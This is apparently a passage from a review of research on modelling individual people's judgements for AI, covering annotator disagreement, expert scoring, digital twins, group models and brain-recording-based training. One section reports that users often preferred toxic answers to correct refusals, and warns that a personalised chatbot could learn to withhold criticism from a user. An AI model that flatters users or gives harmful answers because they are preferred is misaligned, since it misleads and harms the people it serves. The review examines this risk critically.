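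Annotators who disagreed more were harder to predict. On a rating scale from 0 to 1, the squared error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. On a scale from 1 to 5, that is an increase of 0.4, so a typical error of 1 point would become about 1.2 points. The result held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

Lowmanstone and colleagues take this as evidence of bias towards people with popular opinions. Careless rating could produce the same pattern, and only repeated ratings could rule that out.

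People who had supplied more ratings were not significantly easier to predict. The researchers suggest that privacy-conscious people might therefore lose little by withholding data, but they warn that their study is only correlational. People who rate a lot may differ from those who rate little, so comparing them does not show whether Ana would become easier to predict if she doubled her own ratings. Movva and colleagues varied the amount of data from the same people and found that more data helped.

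### Experts whose standards move

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can learn the judgements of individual experts, who might seem easier to model because they can explain their standards. Nine specialists in language technology and IT had scored business proposals for qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers adapted Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to each expert using a small number of scored proposals. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

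| Expert | No adaptation | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning | Targeted editing of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 42% | 34% | 34% |
| C | 2% | 11% | 29% | 23% |
| D | 9% | 30% | 46% | 20% |
| I | 14% | 22% | 34% | 39% |

The unadapted model's judgements matched expert A's about a third of the time and almost never matched expert C's. No single method worked best for everyone.

With the editing method, adding an expert's stated criteria to a description of their background lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 percentage points. The experts had written their criteria after scoring the proposals and may have been justifying their scores in hindsight, or they may have relied on experience they could not put into words. Accuracy also varied with the quality being judged. Across the editing runs, it averaged 36% for technical validity, which an expert can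 judge largely from the proposal itself, and 4% for innovativeness.

About three months later, the experts scored some proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by a point and 37.5% rose by a point. The paper doesn't report how many scores were compared, but there could be as few as eight, since all three percentages are multiples of 12.5%. No score moved by more than a point, so the experts may have kept roughly the same opinion of each proposal even when their exact scores changed.

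A model can predict a person's scores more accurately than the person repeats them, so 37.5% is not necessarily the most that any model could achieve. Suppose an expert would give a proposal a 3 on 60% of occasions and a 4 on 40%. Two of her scores would match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always predicted 3 would be right 60% of the time.

### Simulating a named person

A developer can also describe someone to a language model and ask it to answer as that person would, instead of fitting weights. Researchers call the result a digital twin. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and others built twins from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The twins gave the same answers as the people they modelled to about 69% of questions from a large social survey. When asked again two weeks later, the people repeated about 81% of their own answers, so the twins matched the original answers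 85% as often as the people themselves did.

As with the experts, a model could match people's answers more often than people repeat them. If every question had two options and people were equally firm on every question, someone who repeats 81% of their answers would give their usual answer 89% of the time. Measured against 89%, the twins would score 77% instead of 85%.

Accuracy can also be high without any knowledge of the individual. If 80% of people say yes to a question, a twin that predicts yes for everybody is right 80% of the time, but it cannot distinguish one person from another. A 2025 study by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and others suggests that this happens. Across 19 experiments, twins built from detailed personal data were about 75% accurate, no better than twins built from demographics alone. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged only about 0.2,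 although detailed data improved it.

A fair test therefore compares a person's digital twin with a simple prediction from other people's answers. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) includes baselines that predict each answer from the typical response to that question, with and without the person's demographics. A twin that cannot beat these baselines has learned only how people typically answer the questions.

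### Groups in place of individuals

Collecting data on every person is expensive and intrusive, so some researchers model groups instead. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) presents a model that predicts whether a post is toxic from its text, the annotator's racial group and the group that the post targets. Giving each combination of the four annotator groups and four target groups its own head would require 16 heads, some with hardly any data. The model instead has one head per annotator group and one per target group, eight in all, and adds the outputs of the two that apply.

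On a corpus of social media posts, the model reached an average F1 score of 0.65. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are toxic with the share of toxic posts that the model flags. A model that considers only the target group scored 0.49, so adding information about who is judging helps considerably.

Keeping the disagreements within each group helped much less. A version trained on one majority label per group scored 0.64, which is within the margin of error. The model cannot tell members of the same group apart, so if Ana and Ben are both in one group, it gives them the same prediction for every post. At best, disagreement within the group can make that prediction less confident.

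Parappan and Henao group judgements rather than people by clustering the reasons that annotators give. Ben's judgement of one post can belong to a group concerned with duty, and his judgement of the next to a group concerned with care, so the method doesn't assume that one position describes a person on every topic. But in this version, the model needs an annotator's reason for an item before it can predict their judgement of that item. This makes the prediction a weak test, because if Ben has written that a joke humiliates an old man, his reason already suggests that he finds it offensive.

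### When a personal answer is the wrong one

A perfect model of someone's judgements would not always be a good guide to serving them. On LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and that users often chose a toxic answer over a correct refusal. Reversing the labels of 1,000 such comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 9% to 46% without lowering its other scores. A personalised model would learn this preference from each user who has it. It could also keep showing people political views they already hold.

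Movva and colleagues reply that a developer can personalise only some features. The model can learn that Ben likes paragraphs, which carries little risk, without learning his politics. This works only if someone can tell the harmless features from the others. Community Alignment's annotators preferred answers that framed things optimistically and left out criticism. A chatbot that learned this preference from Ana might stop telling her what is wrong with her business plan, even though the preference could seem to be only about tone.

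For some decisions, other people's judgement matters more than the user's. Ben can decide which toast he wants to hear, but leaving a racist post online also affects the people it attacks. Gupta and colleagues therefore let a developer choose how much weight to give each group's prediction. In their tests, they used only the prediction for the targeted group, reasoning that its members are more likely to recognise the harm. Those members also disagree with each other, so this approach can still overrule many of the people it is meant to protect. A platform also has to work out whom a post targets, and when software did this, the F1 score fell from 0.65 to 0.59.

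A personal model can be wrong even by the person's own standards. The annotator who believed that sarcasm was offensive but often missed it would get a model that doesn't label it offensive either. People can catch some of these errors if the model's features are readable. Movva and colleagues found that Community Alignment's annotators strongly rejected answers that mentioned environmental sustainability, apparently because it was irrelevant to their questions. If Ana saw that a chatbot had classified her as hostile to the environment, she could explain that she had only been looking for a cheap hotel.

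## Training AI directly on brain recordings

A personal model trained on Ben's ratings may predict that he will dislike a toast without capturing why. Some researchers propose recording people's brain activity while they listen or judge, and training AI systems on the recordings as well as the ratings.

### What a scan might add

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) starts from the premise that everything people deliberately say or do originates in their brains. Brain activity must therefore contain whatever produced an action, along with much that never shows in what people say or do, such as an annotator's hesitation between two answers. If a scanner captures some of this hidden activity, a model could learn things from scans that text and ratings leave out.

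The premise is hard to dispute, but whether scanners capture enough has to be tested. Each fMRI voxel combines the activity of many neurons, so a scan could miss Ben's reading of the toast even if it is present in his brain. Donoso offers the idea as a hypothesis and reports no experiments.

The proposal names the regions to record and matches them to weaknesses in current AI models:

| Level | Regions | What they might reveal | Weakness in AI models |
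|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Visual, auditory and touch areas | How things look, sound and feel | Fragile perception |
| Valuation | Ventral striatum, ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex, amygdala, insula | Reward, value, confidence, novelty, effort | Imperfect alignment with human values |
| Execution | Mainly prefrontal, anterior cingulate and parietal cortex | The rule a person is following and the alternatives | Weak planning and reasoning |
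| Integration | Inferior frontal and angular gyri, temporoparietal junction, medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex | Language, concepts, thoughts about oneself and others | Shallow concepts |

Perception, valuation and integration correspond roughly to appearance, value and meaning. Donoso sees a clear opening in valuation, because ratings capture only part of how people value things and some valuation happens automatically. A method called reinforcement learning from human brain would add a valuation signal to the usual training objective:

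$$E_{\pi}\left[r(x,y)+\alpha\,B(x,y)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here *x* is a prompt and *y* an answer, and the first and last terms are the usual reward and KL penalty. The new term, *B*, is weighted by α and measures activity in a region such as the ventral striatum while someone evaluates the answer. Training produces many answers that nobody has read in a scanner, so a second model would have to predict *B* for those.

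*B* depends on the prompt and the answer but not on the person, so opposite reactions from Ana and Ben would cancel out, as with pooled ratings. A developer could fit a separate *B* for each person, but the formula doesn't include this.

A companion method, chain of thought from human brain, would record people's brain activity while they reason. It would penalise a step in a model's reasoning when signals from prefrontal areas suggest that the step is unreliable. This concerns how people solve problems more than how they interpret a remark.

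### Speech models tuned on one listener

Early work used brain data to adjust existing training. *Using Human Brain Activity to Guide Machine Learning* (2017) trained image classifiers, weighting each picture according to fMRI responses to it in visual cortex. Such a weight might show that a picture is a good example of a dog, but not what the dog meant to anyone. *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (2019) instead fine-tuned a text model to predict brain activity. One version was trained first on the participant whose activity was easiest to predict, to test whether the result carried over to other people.

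*Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, 2024) applied the approach to three speech models: Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the part of OpenAI's Whisper that processes sound. The training data were fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to 27 stories, about 6.4 hours of audio. Each model had to predict a listener's response in 30,000 to 50,000 voxels from a stretch of audio.

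The researchers trained a separate model to predict each listener's brain responses. They kept only voxels with a high noise ceiling, estimated from that listener's responses to repeated stories. Each model could therefore have learned responses that were stable but particular to its listener.

On a story held back from training, the brain-tuned versions of Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT predicted activity in language areas about 30% better than the original models. Whisper showed no significant gain. Tuning on shuffled fMRI data made predictions worse than no tuning, so the gain depended on pairing the audio with the right brain responses.

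Brain-tuning also improved all three models on tasks such as recognising words and speech sounds. The exception was recognising a speaker's emotion, where one model got slightly better and two got slightly worse. This task is the closest to Ana and Ben's disagreement over whether the colleague's voice was warm.

Moussa and colleagues averaged these results over the eight listeners, and *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) did the same with its own single-listener models. Such averages cannot show whether a model tuned on Ana predicts Ana better than a model tuned on Ben does.

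### One model for several listeners

Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, tuned a single model on three people, each with about 16 hours of recordings. They matched the three brains by anatomy, on a common cortical surface, and used the same output layer for everyone. The model learned from each person's responses in turn, but it had no input that identified the listener. It therefore had to make the same prediction, *ŷ*, for all of them. The squared error for *n* listeners with responses *yᵢ* splits into two parts:

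$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y)^2=n(\hat y-\bar y)^2+\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar y)^2$$

Only the first part depends on the prediction, and it is smallest when *ŷ* equals the average response, *ȳ*. If a punchline produces a response of 3 in Ana and 1 in Ben, the best prediction is 2. The training target was in effect an average over people, even though the researchers never averaged the recordings.

Moussa and Toneva found that training on individuals' responses worked better than training on averaged responses, and suggest that averaging may discard informative signals from individuals. But the ideal prediction is the same in both cases, so the advantage may come from the training process, for example from more varied updates. Giving each person a separate output layer, which could have captured individual differences, worked less well than using one layer for everyone.

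To test the tuned model, the researchers fitted a new linear map from its features to each listener's voxels. For people whose recordings were not used for tuning, it matched the original model's best score with about a fifth of the data, or a little over an hour of recordings instead of about six. A model tuned on one person needed roughly twice as much data. With all the data, tuning on several people improved predictions by up to 50%. Any personal differences are in the linear maps, which do not affect the speech model's other abilities.

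The model tuned on hours of brain scans also improved on two speech tasks, but there it eventually only matched a version tuned on the text model Llama 2. That version used Llama 2's internal activity as it processed the stories.

Less work exists on text models. Bilgin, St-Laurent and colleagues (2025) described using brain recordings to guide language models as largely unexplored in *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning of Language Models Leads to More Powerful and Generalizable Models*. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tunes language models both towards fMRI recordings and away from them, while preserving their ability to predict text. Comparing the resulting models can show whether a model's language skills depend on the information that predicts brain activity, but not whether the model has captured one reader's interpretation.

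### Brain2Model

Gallo Aquino, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Brain2Model Transfer*, trained small networks on a task and on brain data together. The quantity to minimise is

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{transfer}}$$

where α sets the influence of the brain data. In their first experiment, the transfer part was a contrastive loss, which for example *i* is

$$-\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}}}$$

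Here *S_ij* is the similarity between the brain's activity for example *i* and the network's activity for example *j*. The loss is low when brain and network activity are more similar for the same example than for different ones.

The brain data came from 371 neurons in six epilepsy patients, who watched a series of pictures and accepted or rejected each one. The correct target switched between two pictures whenever the patients found it. The researchers mapped all 17 recording sessions into a common space of seven dimensions. On new sequences, the network's accuracy rose from 96.7% without brain data to 98.7% with it, cutting errors by about 60%. The 98.7% came from the best of ten settings of α. Replacing the brain data with random noise gave worse results than using no brain data.

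Random noise is a weak control, though. Gallo Aquino and colleagues built the common space using the time elapsed within each trial, so it may mostly encode timing, which random noise lacks. They acknowledge that the structure of the noise in neural data could explain part of the gain, and suggest comparing the neural data with shuffled or artificial data that have the same statistics.

The second experiment used latent transfer, which directly minimises the squared difference between the network's internal code and the brain data. Nine people drove through a virtual city while the researchers recorded EEG from 64 channels. The network learned to compress street scenes from another simulator into 64 numbers and then reconstruct the scenes. At the best setting, brain data reduced the reconstruction error by 11%, from 0.080 to 0.071. The researchers excluded 5 of 110 training runs in which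 the error grew out of control.

| Experiment | Training target | Could the model learn a personal interpretation? |
|---|---|---|
| Moussa and colleagues | One listener's own responses | Possibly, but average results cannot show it |
| Moussa and Toneva | Three listeners matched by anatomy, with one output layer | No, the best prediction is their average |
| Gallo Aquino and colleagues, pictures | Six patients mapped into a common space | No, every picture has a correct answer |
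| Gallo Aquino and colleagues, driving | Nine drivers pooled by EEG channel | No, the network has no information about who is driving |

### Predicting the brain of someone new

A developer can't scan someone for every answer an AI model produces. Donoso suggests that early experiments could use TRIBE v2, a Meta model that predicts brain responses from video, sound and text. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues trained it on about 450 hours of fMRI from 25 people and tested it on 695 others (*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, 2026).

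TRIBE v2 passes a stimulus through three existing AI models and combines their features in another network. A final layer, with separate weights for each person, turns the result into predicted activity across the brain. During training, the model replaced the personal weights with a shared "unseen subject" layer 10% of the time. That layer learns to predict the group's response, and the model uses it for people who weren't in the training data.

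In all four test datasets, these predictions matched the group's average response better than most individual recordings did. In the dataset with the clearest signal, the correlation was near 0.4, about twice that of the median participant. Noise and personal responses in Ana's recording both lower its correlation with the average. TRIBE v2's predictions can therefore match the average better than her recording does, even though the model uses no data about her.

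d'Ascoli and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on half of each new person's data, at most an hour. Predictions improved significantly in every dataset, and were two to four times as accurate as those of a linear model trained only on that person. But this comparison mixes what TRIBE v2 learned about Ana with what it already knew from other people. The gain over its predictions before fine-tuning would be more informative, but the paper plots that gain without stating its size.

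Even that gain could come partly from adapting to the new study's scanner and stimuli, not just to the person, because fine-tuning changed all of the model's weights. Fine-tuning a model only on Ben's data and testing it on Ana's would help separate the two effects.

*Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) uses the group-level predictions as synthetic fMRI data. If a developer used them for *B* in Donoso's formula, Ana and Ben would get the same value for every toast. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that such predictions depend on the AI models that supply the features, so a synthetic signal may partly repeat what AI models have already learned.

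### Obstacles and replies

Brain-tuning takes a lot of recording. Tuning on three people worked better for new listeners than tuning on one, but only with more than about six hours of stories. TRIBE v2's training data included an average of 67 hours from each of four participants, and the model's accuracy was still rising with more data. Donoso replies that studies have found improvements with as few as six or eight participants, and that adding EEG to existing annotation sessions would cost little. But EEG mainly records the cortex, so it would largely miss the ventral striatum and the amygdala, two of the regions Donoso recommends for valuation.

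The signal is also weak. Suppose one hearing of a toast gives a valuation signal with a reliability of 0.1. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging nine hearings raises the reliability to 0.5. If Ana hears the toast nine times, the average keeps her personal response, but the joke becomes less funny to her with repetition. Using nine people who each hear it once avoids that problem, but averaging their responses removes most of what is personal. Donoso argues that AI training can tolerate noise because it can use group-level statistics. This is a good reply if the aim is to learn what people share, but those statistics lose the personal part of each response.

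Even a clear signal can have several causes. Donoso links the ventral striatum to reward, effort, novelty and the confirmation of a new rule, so activity there could mean that Ben enjoyed the toast or that it surprised him. The proposed remedy is to record several regions at once, along with eye movements, heart rate and other signs of attention or stress. A person's state also changes during a session. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *State of Mind* that models that use only the stimulus as input do not track these changes. They add that prediction accuracy alone does not separate a person's state from their response to the stimulus.

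The brain-tuning and Brain2Model experiments described above measured brain predictions, speech tasks, correct responses and image reconstruction, but none tested whether training on people's brain recordings made a model agree better with their values. Donoso cites a 2026 study by Zhang and others, which used EEG to align a language model's outputs with human preferences in image generation, as possible early evidence. Using personal signals would also raise the privacy risk, because a developer would have to link each recording to a person, and the recordings would include reactions that person never chose to express. Donoso calls for stronger consent and data protection.

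Donoso also considers the view that brain data are useful only when they cost less than behavioural data or contain information that behaviour cannot reveal. A developer could test this by recording annotators' EEG while they rate answers, then using three models to predict their choices a month later. One model would use only their ratings, another would add their own recordings, and the third would add someone else's. If annotators' own recordings improved predictions more than someone else's did, they would contain a useful personal signal. To be worth collecting, they would also have to improve predictions more than spending the same money on asking the annotators further questions, such as why an answer made them laugh.
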